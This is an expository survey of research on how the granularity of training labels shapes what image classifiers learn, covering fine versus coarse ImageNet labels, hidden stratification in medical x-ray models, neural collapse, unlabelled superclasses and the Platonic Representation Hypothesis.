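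Now the network sees a hard image, a Persian whose ears are out of view. The score for "cat" is only 0.5. If the image also contains a trace of the common dog feature at 15% of its normal strength, the score for "dog" is $0.15 \times 5 = 0.75$, and the network gives the wrong answer. (The numbers are invented, and this ignores the thresholds and the noise.)

With fine labels, each of the 20 classes has its own score and detectors. Only the ten Persian images strengthen the detectors behind the "Persian" score, and all ten contain both the common cat feature and the Persian coat, so the detectors for these two features now grow at similar speeds. If they share the same total of 5.5 equally, each contributes 2.75. To answer "cat or dog?", the network compares the highest-scoring cat breed with the highest-scoring dog breed. The hard image gets 2.75 for cat and about $0.15 \times 2.75 = 0.41$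 for dog, so the network now classifies it correctly.

The theorems generalise this. Under coarse labels, the detectors for a subclass feature are weaker by a factor of order $k$, and their response is at most of order $\log(d)/k$. The error rate on easy images goes to zero as $d$ grows, but the error rate on hard images stays above a fixed level, even after very long training. Under fine labels, both go to zero. The proofs require $k$ to grow with $d$, faster than a certain power of $\log d$ but no faster than $d^{0.4}$, so they don't strictly cover a case with ten breeds.

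They also rest on the favourable assumptions that there are no labelling errors and that every subclass has a visual feature that exactly matches its place in the hierarchy. ImageNet, where "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, meets neither condition. Each class in the model also has its own neurons, whereas the classes in a real network share most of theirs. Hong and colleagues describe their setting as an exaggerated version of what happens in practice, where some training images would be hard.

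### Cutting ImageNet's labels at different levels

To test the idea on real images, Hong and colleagues used the full ImageNet collection, with 12.7 million training images and 21,843 labels. They replaced each image's label with a broader one by moving a fixed number of steps up the WordNet hierarchy. They then pretrained the same network, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, on each version of the labels and tested it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. The images were the same each time, so any difference in the results comes from the labels.

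The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet-1k both when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the new task and when they froze it and trained only a linear probe.

| Steps up WordNet | Classes in pretraining | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy of linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,843 | 82.51% | 81.45% |
| 1 | 5,995 | 81.28% | 78.33% |
| 2 | 2,281 | 80.26% | 75.66% |
| 4 | 519 | 77.53% | 68.95% |
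| 6 | 160 | 75.53% | 63.65% |
| 9 | 38 | 72.75% | 57.35% |

Accuracy falls at every step. The same kind of network trained on ImageNet-1k alone reaches 77.91%, a figure the researchers took from the paper that introduced that network. In an earlier version of the study, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out that pretraining with around a thousand classes or fewer barely improves on this baseline, even though the pretraining set has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1k.

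The probe results fall by 24 points from top to bottom, compared with 10 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can evidently recover much of the loss because it adjusts all the network's weights using the detailed labels.

However, the theory is about training on fine labels to do a coarse task, while ImageNet-1k is itself a detailed task with 1,000 classes. Pretraining labels with only 38 classes merge many things that the network has to separate in the test, so it's not surprising that the network does badly.

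A smaller experiment fits the theory better. The researchers pretrained on the same sets of labels, then fine-tuned the network to say whether an image shows a living thing. A network trained only on that task had an error rate of 7.90%. Pretraining with 38 classes lowered it to 7.55%, with 519 classes to 6.97%, and with all 21,843 to 6.56%. Finer labels helped even on about the coarsest task possible, although the finest lowered the error by just 1.3 points. The researchers pretrained only one network per level because of the cost, so small differences between neighbouring levels (5,995 classes did slightly worse than 2,281) may be due to chance.

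These overall accuracies fit the theory, but they don't directly show that the extra correct answers came from images that lacked the common feature.

### The extra distinctions have to mean something

Hong and colleagues tested whether splitting classes at random improves a network, as it would if more classes were always better. They used 500,000 training images from iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things classified in a biological hierarchy, and always tested on sorting images into 11 broad groups. A ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, had an error rate of 5.25% when trained with only those 11 groups as labels.

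With biological labels, the error fell to 4.83% at 273 classes and 4.79% at 1,103, then rose to 4.84% at 6,485, an increase about the size of the variation between runs. The increase was clearer in a larger network, ResNet-50, where the error went from 4.20% at 1,103 classes to 4.33% at 6,485.

Assigning class labels at random raised the error rate to between 6.10% and 6.61%, whether there were 22 classes or 500,000. Random labels don't correspond to any visual pattern, so the network can fit them only by memorising incidental details of particular photographs.

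The researchers also created categories automatically, using a clustering algorithm to group images with similar representations in CLIP, a model of the same kind as OpenCLIP. When they clustered each of the 11 broad groups separately, the error was 5.14% with 22 clusters and rose to 5.37% with 22,528. When they clustered the whole dataset at once, so that a cluster could mix animals and plants, the error was between 5.42% and 5.60%, which is worse than using no finer labels. They conclude that the finer categories have to fit the target task.

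The same approach also failed on ImageNet-1k. Splitting each class into two, four or eight clusters gave error rates of 23.4% or more, compared with 23.28% without splitting. ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, and the researchers suspect that the new classes were too small to learn from.

### Why other experiments found smaller effects

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) came to a much less favourable view of fine labels than Hong and colleagues did eight years later. They merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones, kept all 1.2 million images, and trained AlexNet, the convolutional network that was then the most popular starting point for other tasks. They then fine-tuned it to detect objects in the PASCAL dataset and classify scenes in SUN.

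On PASCAL, the score (mean average precision, where higher is better) fell from 58.3 with all 1,000 classes to 55.5 with 127. On SUN, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 48.7%. Networks without pretraining scored 41.3 on PASCAL and 35.7% on SUN, so pretraining on 127 classes kept about four-fifths of the benefit on both datasets. When the classes were merged differently, networks pretrained on 753 or 918 classes did slightly better on SUN than the network pretrained on all 1,000. Huh and colleagues concluded that fine-grained recognition is "only marginally helpful" for learning features that transfer.

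Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues studied a related question about robustness in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (NeurIPS 2023). They pretrained many networks on ImageNet, then fine-tuned them to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They tested the networks on new photographs from the same cameras and on photographs from different cameras. Among networks with the same pretraining, the score on the first test closely predicts the score on the second. A group of networks has higher "effective robustness" if it does better on the unfamiliar cameras than its scores on the familiar ones would predict.

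Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 232 lowered this robustness slightly. It fell no further at 85 or 37 classes, then dropped noticeably again at 17. Networks pretrained with only five classes were still much more robust than networks without pretraining. The number of images mattered more. When Ramanujan and colleagues kept all 1,000 classes but cut the images to 5,000, almost all the benefit of pretraining disappeared.

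These results contradict Hong and colleagues' less than they seem to, partly because the two teams compared their results with different things. Huh and colleagues lost 3.5 points on SUN when they cut the number of classes by a factor of eight, and called the drop small because the network was still far better than one without pretraining. Hong and colleagues lost 4.7 points when they went from 2,281 classes to 160, a factor of 14. The losses are similar, though the comparison is rough because the tasks are different.

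The target tasks also matter. Classifying ImageNet-1k images requires many of the same distinctions that the coarser labels removed. PASCAL has only 20 kinds of object, and SUN has 397 kinds of scene rather than object. Both Huh and colleagues and Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks, which hides part of the loss, as the linear probes in the table suggest. Huh and colleagues said that a test with little or no fine-tuning might be more appropriate, and that PASCAL and SUN might be too similar to ImageNet. They also found that their coarsely trained network could still distinguish many of the fine classes.

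Coarse labels could make a network less accurate on familiar and unfamiliar cameras alike without lowering its effective robustness. So although Ramanujan and colleagues' results show that coarse labels preserve much of the protection against a change of cameras, they don't show that the networks learned equally many features.

### When finer labels cost accuracy

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how large the network is, how much data it has, and how the categories are arranged. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, start from the loss. A network trained on breeds gives the answer "dog" a probability equal to the sum of its probabilities for all the breeds. The probability of "beagle" is then the probability of "dog" times the probability that a dog is a beagle. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

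$$L_{\text{fine}} = L_{\text{coarse}} + L_{\text{intra-class}}$$

The second term measures how badly the network confuses the breeds with each other. If the network gives a picture of a beagle probabilities of 0.7 for beagle, 0.2 for terrier and 0.1 for teapot, the loss of 0.36 splits into 0.11 for uncertainty about whether it is a dog and 0.25 for uncertainty about which breed it is. With only the labels "dog" and "teapot", training could reduce only the 0.11. With breed labels, the loss still pushes the network strongly to learn finer details after it can almost tell dogs from teapots. This is also why the rare features in Hong and colleagues' model get learned.

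The extra term can help when there is little data. Many different settings of the weights then fit the coarse labels perfectly, and the extra term steers training toward those that also separate the breeds, which tend to work better on new images. When there is a lot of data, a small network may lack the capacity for both tasks, so separating the breeds lowers its accuracy on the coarse task somewhat.

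Pirovano and colleagues saw both effects in small networks with one hidden layer. They took eight classes from each of several standard datasets and merged them into two groups of four. On handwritten Japanese characters, training on the eight classes gave better accuracy on the two groups when there were few training images, but training directly on the two groups was better when there were many. With the larger training sets, the network trained on eight classes also began to misclassify its own training images, a sign that it had trouble fitting the harder task. The pattern was similar for digits, clothing and small photographs. In general, fine labels did better when the network had many weights per training image, although the crossover point differed between datasets.

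Whether fine labels helped also depended on how the classes were grouped. Suppose the fine classes are cats, dogs, cars and trucks. If the coarse task is to separate animals from vehicles, the network can detect wheels or paws, and the boundary between cats and dogs doesn't help. Pirovano and colleagues call this high boundary redundancy. If the task is instead to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, the network needs the boundary between cats and dogs, so redundancy is low. Fine labels consistently helped with the second grouping but never with the first.

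The researchers couldn't find a general way to measure redundancy in real images, so they also built an artificial dataset of points on concentric circles, in which the two coarse classes alternate from one circle to the next. When each circle was its own fine class, the fine and coarse boundaries were identical, and fine training never did worse than coarse training. As they mixed the fine classes within each circle, the advantage of fine training shrank and then became a disadvantage for larger datasets.

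Pirovano's doctoral thesis on the same work, *How Data Organization Shapes Neural Network Learning*, tests all 35 ways of dividing eight kinds of clothing and accessories into two groups of four. Fine labels improved accuracy by up to 3.5% on the hardest groupings, such as sandals, dresses, bags and shirts against ankle boots, coats, sneakers and pullovers. They had almost no effect on the easiest grouping, which separated clothes from shoes and bags.

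In Pirovano and colleagues' tests, fine labels helped least with sensible groups, such as animals and vehicles, and most with arbitrary ones. This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that the fine categories must fit the coarse ones. The likely explanation is that the members of an arbitrary group, such as cats and trucks, share no visible feature, so the network has to learn what each looks like anyway, and separate labels make that easier. Animals do share features, so fine labels can help only with the unusual images that lack them. A very small network may also not have room for the extra detail.

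These crossover points may not hold for modern networks. Pirovano and colleagues added convolutional networks in the July 2026 version of their paper, and the grouping with low redundancy again gained more from fine labels. But in AlexNet, the largest network they tried, the trend reversed when the number of weights per image became very high. They don't yet have an explanation, and they haven't tested transformers.

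Finer labels have also improved accuracy in medicine. Pirovano describes a system by Esteva and colleagues that sorts skin conditions into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic (not a growth). It was right 69.4% of the time when trained on just these three categories, and 72.1% of the time when trained on 757 specific diseases, with its answers then merged into the three categories. Pirovano suggests that the features that distinguish one malignant disease from another are related to those that distinguish malignant from benign, so learning the first helps with the second.

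### What a coarse diagnosis can conceal

In medical imaging, a coarse label can also hide a dangerous weakness in a model. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies datasets in which one diagnostic label covers several visually and medically different conditions, a problem it calls hidden stratification. A model can do badly on one of these subgroups and still have an excellent average score, because the larger subgroups dominate the average. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

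Their most worrying case concerns pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. They examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays from 30,805 patients, each labelled for 14 conditions. The standard treatment for pneumothorax is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an x-ray. The label "pneumothorax" covers patients with and without a drain, even though an untreated pneumothorax can kill and one that already has a drain is usually harmless.

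A radiologist on the team labeled which pneumothorax patients in the test images had a drain. The researchers then calculated the AUC for each group. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random x-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax as a whole, 0.94 for patients with a drain, and 0.77 for patients without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

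The drain is much like the common feature in Hong and colleagues' model. It is obvious, appears in most of the images with the label, and lets a network lower its loss a lot by detecting it. The signs of the collapsed lung are subtler, and the x-rays without a drain are the hard images. A separate training label for untreated pneumothorax might have forced the network to learn those signs, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues added labels only to the test set, so their study didn't test this.

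They compared three ways of finding such subgroups. In schema completion, an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels them in the test data. They did this for a model that detects hip fractures in x-rays with an almost perfect AUC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of those that the radiologist considered subtle and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. This method can't reveal a subgroup that the expert didn't think of, and labelling every possible subgroup takes too long.

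In error auditing, a radiologist looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. The team discovered the problem with chest drains this way, when they saw that x-rays without a drain were very common among the cases the model had missed. An audit requires less labelling, but it depends on someone noticing the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to stand out.

The last method is automatic. The researchers divided the network's representations of all the test images with one label into two to five clusters, then looked for a pair of clusters with very different error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, so a person looking at the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference.

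Clustering failed to separate the subgroups in a set of bone and joint x-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The model's AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for those showing worn joints, but the clusters contained similar proportions of each. Finer categories alone might not have closed the gap, because the original labels marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal.

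## What does a network learn that its labels do not say?

Clustering exposed the chest-drain problem because the network's representations separated patients with a drain from patients without one, although none of the training labels recorded drains. Networks evidently learn some distinctions that nobody labelled. But a well-known finding about classifiers seems to imply that long training should erase these distinctions.

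### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training standard image classifiers after the models had reached 100% accuracy on their training images, and found a pattern they named neural collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes its parts. The representations of all the training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean. The class means spread out evenly, at the same distance from their common centre and with the same angle between every pair. The weights the network uses to score each class come to point in the same direction as that class's mean.

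With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is $-1/(K-1)$. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cosine is about $-0.001$, so every mean is almost at a right angle to every other. All the means are the same distance apart, so the mean for "beagle" is exactly as far from the mean for "terrier" as from the mean for "teapot".

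Theorists usually explain the collapse with a simplified model in which training can set each image's vector $h$ directly, without computing it from the pixels. The loss depends only on these vectors, the class weights and the labels. Two beagle pictures have the same label, so swapping their vectors leaves the loss unchanged. With a small added penalty on long vectors, the loss is lowest when the two vectors are identical. Because this calculation doesn't use the pixels, it suggests that the labels alone determine the final representation.

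The way labels are written as numbers can matter too. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) analysed the simplified model with one-hot labels, equally large classes and a squared-error loss. As they increased a penalty on the classifier's bias terms (constants added to each class's score), the class means moved from the evenly spread arrangement to one in which they were all at right angles to one another, like the one-hot labels.

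Real networks often don't reach this limit. *Neural Collapse by Design* notes that standard training doesn't enforce it in practice, and earlier studies disagree about whether images outside the training set also collapse.

### Ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether labels alone determine what a network learns by giving different kinds of pictures the same label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, so that "airplane" and "dog" shared one label and "cat" and "ship" shared another. They trained a ResNet-18 on these five labels and tracked the average distance between representations for every possible pair of the ten original classes.

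Early in training, the network's representations of the pictures formed ten clusters, one for each original class, even though the labels merged those classes into five pairs. If only the labels mattered, airplanes would have been as close to dogs, which shared their label, as to other airplanes. The five clusters that neural collapse predicts appeared after the network had reached 100% training accuracy. Even then, each consisted of two smaller clusters, one for each original class, and these were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

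Collapse and hidden structure can coexist because the usual measure of collapse compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how representations vary around their class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ describes how the class means vary around their common centre. Suppose the five class means are 10 units apart. Within one merged class, the dogs are 0.1 from the airplanes, and individual dogs differ by about 0.01. The merged class is tiny compared with the distance between classes, but the gap between dogs and airplanes is still ten times the variation among dogs, and a linear probe can magnify it.

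To measure how much information survived the merging, Yang and colleagues took the network's representations of the pictures in each merged class, reduced them to two dimensions, and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups. A linear probe trained with the resulting ten groups as labels classified over 93% of the test images correctly, about the same as when the same network trains on all ten labels. The researchers did specify that each merged class had two parts, and they matched groups to class names in whichever way gave the best score, but the network never received a label that separated a dog from an airplane.

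They also tried the reverse, randomly splitting each of the ten classes in half to make 20 labels. Ten clusters again appeared first. By the end, training on these labels had separated the halves, but the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

These findings depend on the network. DenseNet, another convolutional design, gave similar results, but VGG never separated the merged classes, even early in training. Yang and colleagues don't know why.

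### Does this contradict the theory of coarse labels?

In Hong and colleagues' theory, from the previous section, a network trained on coarse labels barely learns the features of subclasses. Yet Yang and colleagues recovered almost perfect subclasses from coarse labels. This may be because the merged classes had nothing in common, though neither team tested this explanation directly. In Hong and colleagues' model, all cats share an easy feature, and the network can stop learning once it detects that feature. Airplanes and dogs share no such feature, so a network trained to give them the same label must learn to detect both.

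Yang and colleagues' theorem fits this reading. They prove that when four clusters of artificial data share two labels, clusters with the same label stay separate in a small network's representations. But the theorem assumes that the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, so clusters with the same label have no feature in common.

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which its makers sorted into 20 superclasses of five related classes each. A ResNet-18 trained on the superclasses mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated both from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When trained on 20 random groups of the same 100 classes, the network separated the original classes much better. In an experiment with artificial data, the separation between two subclasses faded as they were moved closer together. The evidence from CIFAR-100 consists of plots, which don't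 show how much information the network had lost.

In *Grafit*, Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) tested natural superclasses by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same 127 broad classes that Huh, Agrawal and Efros had used in 2016. They then tested it on the original 1,000 classes with a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new image using the labels of the training images with the most similar representations. They ran the same tests on CIFAR-100.

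| Dataset | Classes in training | Nearest neighbours, fine classes | Linear probe, fine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 127 | 54.7% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 71.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 82.7% | 82.7% |

When a network is trained on coarse labels such as "dog", the picture it places nearest to a beagle is often a dog of another breed, but a linear probe can still pick out the beagles almost as well as if the network had trained on breeds. The coarse labels change which differences most affect the distances between pictures, but remove very little of the information about breed.

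More survives here than the "nothing in common" explanation predicts, since the 127 classes are natural ones whose members do share features. The result is also hard to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' own experiment, in which cutting the pretraining labels to 160 classes lowered a linear probe's accuracy by about 18 points. They used a transformer and the full ImageNet collection, while Touvron and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 600 passes, with heavy random changes to the images. Any of these differences might matter, and nobody seems to have isolated the cause. VGG kept less than the explanation predicts, because it lost the distinction between airplanes and dogs even though they share no obvious feature. So the similarity of the merged classes explains part of the pattern, and the architecture and training method probably explain much of the rest.

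In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020) take a position closer to Hong and colleagues'. They argue that networks trained only on coarse labels often neglect fine patterns, and illustrate this with 512 artificial images made of large and small patches. The large patches determine 32 coarse classes, and the small patches determine 128 finer classes. A network trained on the coarse classes can ignore the small patches.

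The disagreement is partly about what it means to learn a feature. A linear probe tests whether the information is in the representation, while Hong and colleagues' theory concerns whether the network answers correctly when the common feature is missing. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can pass the first test and fail the second, because subclasses are often separable in the representations of networks trained only on coarse labels, even when those networks misclassify the rare ones.

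They argue that this is to be expected. If a network's representations of two subclasses had the same distribution, it would make errors on both at the same rate. If it does much worse on one subclass, more of that subclass must lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the two are at least partly separable. The low accuracy on x-rays without a chest drain therefore implies that the network represented them differently from x-rays with one.

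Sohoni and colleagues used this to improve networks' accuracy on their worst subclasses without new labels. Their method, George, clusters the representations within each class, uses the clusters as subclass labels, and trains a new network to minimise its loss on whichever cluster it does worst on. Across four image tasks, this lowered the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average. The same training with the true subclass labels lowered it by 51%, so the clusters provided a little under half the benefit of real labels.

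### Superclasses that nobody labelled

Networks also find groups broader than their labels. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes in the usual way. After each pass through the data, they checked whether each network's answers were at least in the right superclass. The three superclasses, based on WordNet, were artefacts (522 classes), animals (398) and other (80).

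A ResNet-50 came within 5% of its final accuracy on these superclasses after six passes. It took 64 passes to do the same when the researchers instead sorted the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes. The network therefore learned to tell animals from artefacts long before it could reliably name the animal, although no label contained the word "animal" or linked one animal class to another.

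Malashin and colleagues suggest that this happens because classes in the same superclass share features, so those features appear in more images and their detectors train faster. Hong and colleagues' theory relies on the same mechanism.

The structure fades somewhat with more training. Malashin and colleagues compared the distances between classes in the network with their distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five passes through the data, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. Neural collapse would produce this decline, because a network that spaces all its class means equally far apart no longer places beagles closer to terriers than to teapots.

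An older and smaller network shows a similar pattern. Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, retrained AlexNet and compared the similarities between its categories with those in WordNet. The correlation was 0.60 after one pass through the training images, when the network could name only 8.9% of images correctly. To test whether related objects might seem similar merely because they appear in the same photographs or against similar backgrounds, they retrained it on pictures of single objects against white backgrounds. The similarities between its categories still had a correlation of 0.83 with those in the original network.

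The match with WordNet was closer for living things (0.70) than for artefacts (0.41), probably because WordNet groups animals largely by descent, and related animals tend to look alike, whereas it groups many artefacts by their use.

Huang and colleagues also trained AlexNet to sort the same images into two categories, living things and artefacts, or into 19, such as birds, canines and furnishings. In the first four layers, the relations between the original classes were almost the same as in a network trained with 1,000 labels, with correlations above 0.89. In later layers these relations were coarser, especially in the network with two categories. The photographs thus seem to shape mainly the early layers, while the labels change the later ones.

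If networks find the hierarchy themselves, supplying it should add little, and the gains do seem to be small. In *Hierarchy in Vision Models*, a set of notes on the research, Stevens lists a 2022 method that used the hierarchy in training and reached 79.1% on ImageNet, against 77.6% for ordinary cross-entropy. The notes' conclusion that training objectives that include the hierarchy "never outperform regular objectives" is therefore too strong.

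The dataset builder still has some influence on the results of these experiments. WordNet supplied the 1,000 categories and was also the standard for judging the result, and training on a list with 120 dog breeds favors features for dogs. A different list might lead to a different hierarchy.

### Training without a list of classes

Self-supervised training uses no category labels. In a common version, a program makes two copies of each picture with, for example, different crops and colours, and training pushes the network to represent them alike. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR also push the representations of different pictures apart.

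Xu and colleagues describe this as classification in which every image is its own class. A label for one of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would then carry about 20 bits, twice as many as a label for one of 1,000 classes. But those bits don't indicate which images belong together. Any grouping has to come from the pixels, the network's design and the alterations the developer chose. The alterations resemble a labelling decision, because they define what counts as the same thing. For example, changing colours at random trains the network to ignore colour, even where colour distinguishes two species of bird.

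Touvron and colleagues tested which categories appear in this way. They trained their Grafit network on the 2018 version of iNaturalist, once without labels and once with species labels. They then used each new photograph's nearest neighbours to classify it at each biological rank.

| Rank | Number of categories | Trained without labels | Trained with species labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | 6 | 95.5% | 98.3% |
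| Phylum | 25 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Class | 57 | 82.2% | 95.0% |
| Order | 272 | 54.0% | 87.3% |
| Family | 1,118 | 33.7% | 82.1% |
| Genus | 4,401 | 20.5% | 75.5% |
| Species | 8,142 | 15.9% | 67.7% |

Accuracy would fall from kingdoms to species in any case, because there are more categories to confuse. But the gap between the columns also grows, from about 3 points for kingdoms to more than 50 for genera and species. The network learns broad biological groups nearly as well without labels, but needs labels for most of the fine ones. This contrast looks sharper than it is for two reasons. Kingdoms are easy, and even a much weaker method without labels got 70.9% on them, though only 0.3% on species. Nearest-neighbour accuracy also underestimates what a representation contains, as the ImageNet results showed.

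SimCLR has the same weakness. Stevens summarises a 2022 study by Cole and colleagues in which SimCLR did worse than training with labels on the finest categories, and offers a plausible reason. A contrastive method pushes apart randomly selected pictures. Most of these are very different from each other, so the network can separate a finch from a truck without learning anything about finches.

Adding self-supervision to coarse labels can help a network distinguish finer classes. When Touvron and colleagues added self-supervision to training on the 127 broad ImageNet classes, nearest-neighbour accuracy on the 1,000 fine classes rose from 54.7% to 65.0%. Their full method, which also replaces cross-entropy with a loss designed for nearest-neighbour classification, reached 69.1%. The labels provided a rough grouping of the pictures, and self-supervision preserved differences that training on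 the labels alone would have made less prominent.

Today's large vision encoders, networks that turn images into representations for other systems to use, follow both approaches. Meta's DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, from August 2025, train without labels, but the older categories still influenced them through the choice of images. DINOv2's builders gathered many of its training images by searching the web for ones similar to those in ImageNet and other curated datasets. Google's SigLIP 2, from February 2025, learns from captions and adds self-supervised objectives.

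CLIP also learns from captions. During training it has to match a batch of pictures to their captions, so the other captions in the batch act as the wrong answers for each picture. There is no fixed list of classes, but captions still carry an ontology, because each writer decides which objects to mention, how specifically to name them, and what is too obvious to include. "My dog asleep on the sofa" supplies two categories and a relation between them, while an ImageNet label supplies only one category. But the caption doesn't give the breed, so a model trained on millions of captions like it gets less training signal for learning breeds than one trained on ImageNet.

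The caption's words are also part of the input, which is why OpenCLIP did much better on ImageNet's "canoe" pictures when the class was called "kayak". Caption training therefore combines the partition and description routes, and thousands of strangers, rather than one team, choose the categories.

### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Some researchers think that the categories people supply matter less than they seem to, because the world has a structure that any good learner will find. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds in the same environment would come to use roughly the same concepts. Minyoung Huh and three colleagues made a similar claim about neural networks in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared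 statistical model of reality, even if one network trains on images and another on text.

*Natural Latents* (2025) is a mathematical study of two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but may use different latent variables, which are quantities in their models that they don't observe directly, such as the breed of a dog in a photograph. The philosopher W. V. Quine had pointed out that two models can agree on every prediction and still have completely different internal structures. The paper examines when one agent's latent variable must nevertheless be a function of the other's.

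Take two parts of a photograph, the ears $X_1$ and the coat $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know $\Lambda$, the ears tell you nothing more about the coat.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out $\Lambda$ from the ears alone, and also from the coat alone.

Suppose one agent has a variable $\Lambda$ that satisfies redundancy, so it is a function of the ears and also a function of the coat. Another agent has a variable $\Lambda'$ that satisfies mediation, so the ears and the coat are independent given $\Lambda'$. Then $\Lambda$ must be independent of itself given $\Lambda'$. Only a constant is independent of itself, so anyone who knows $\Lambda'$ can work out $\Lambda$. The theorems allow for small errors, so the conditions need to hold only approximately.

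These conditions can help us think about which labels a network would find on its own. The merged class "airplane or dog" satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because even if you know a picture belongs to it, seeing a wing still tells you not to expect fur. The original ten classes come closer to satisfying both, and they are the ones that emerged in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Norfolk and Norwich terriers differ mainly in their ears. You can't tell them apart by coat alone, so redundancy fails, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that another learner will make the distinction. This application is only suggestive, because the theorem is about agents that model everything they observe, while a classifier has to predict only the labels.

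Tests of the Platonic hypothesis measure whether real networks agree. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each pair $i$, they found the $k$ pictures that a vision network represents as most similar, $N_k^a(i)$, and the $k$ captions that a language model represents as most similar, $N_k^b(i)$. The score is the share that the two lists have in common:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^a(i) \cap N_k^b(i)|}{k}$$

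They set $k$ to 10 and found that the average score increased with the capability of the language model.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises the most damaging objection. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may simply be the other vehicles, so two networks can agree without representing cars in the same way. When the researchers repeated the test on that set with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score was 0.135, which means the two networks shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures and captions instead, the score fell to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the two lists of ten usually have nothing in common.

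Koepke and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision network finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same model of car, and both are reasonable matches. Agreement between image and text models held steady when the researchers always compared the nearest 1% of the collection, however large it was. Two vision networks continued to agree with each other even in large collections. Image and text models therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of each differently. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions closed the gap.

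Some of the earlier evidence for convergence was also a side effect of model size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that many similarity measures give a positive score even for unrelated representations, and that this score grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. Larger models have more dimensions and more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models, so larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

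To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

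Koepke and colleagues doubt that these neighbourhoods are local. Ten neighbours out of about a thousand is 1% of the collection, which is wide enough to reflect broad categories. So they think the agreement that remained after the correction is the same coarse overlap they found.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives more weight to training than earlier work did. It finds that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity independently trained models reliably share. It also reports that the correction changed the trend for the LLaMA-1 language models from 0.68 to −0.85.

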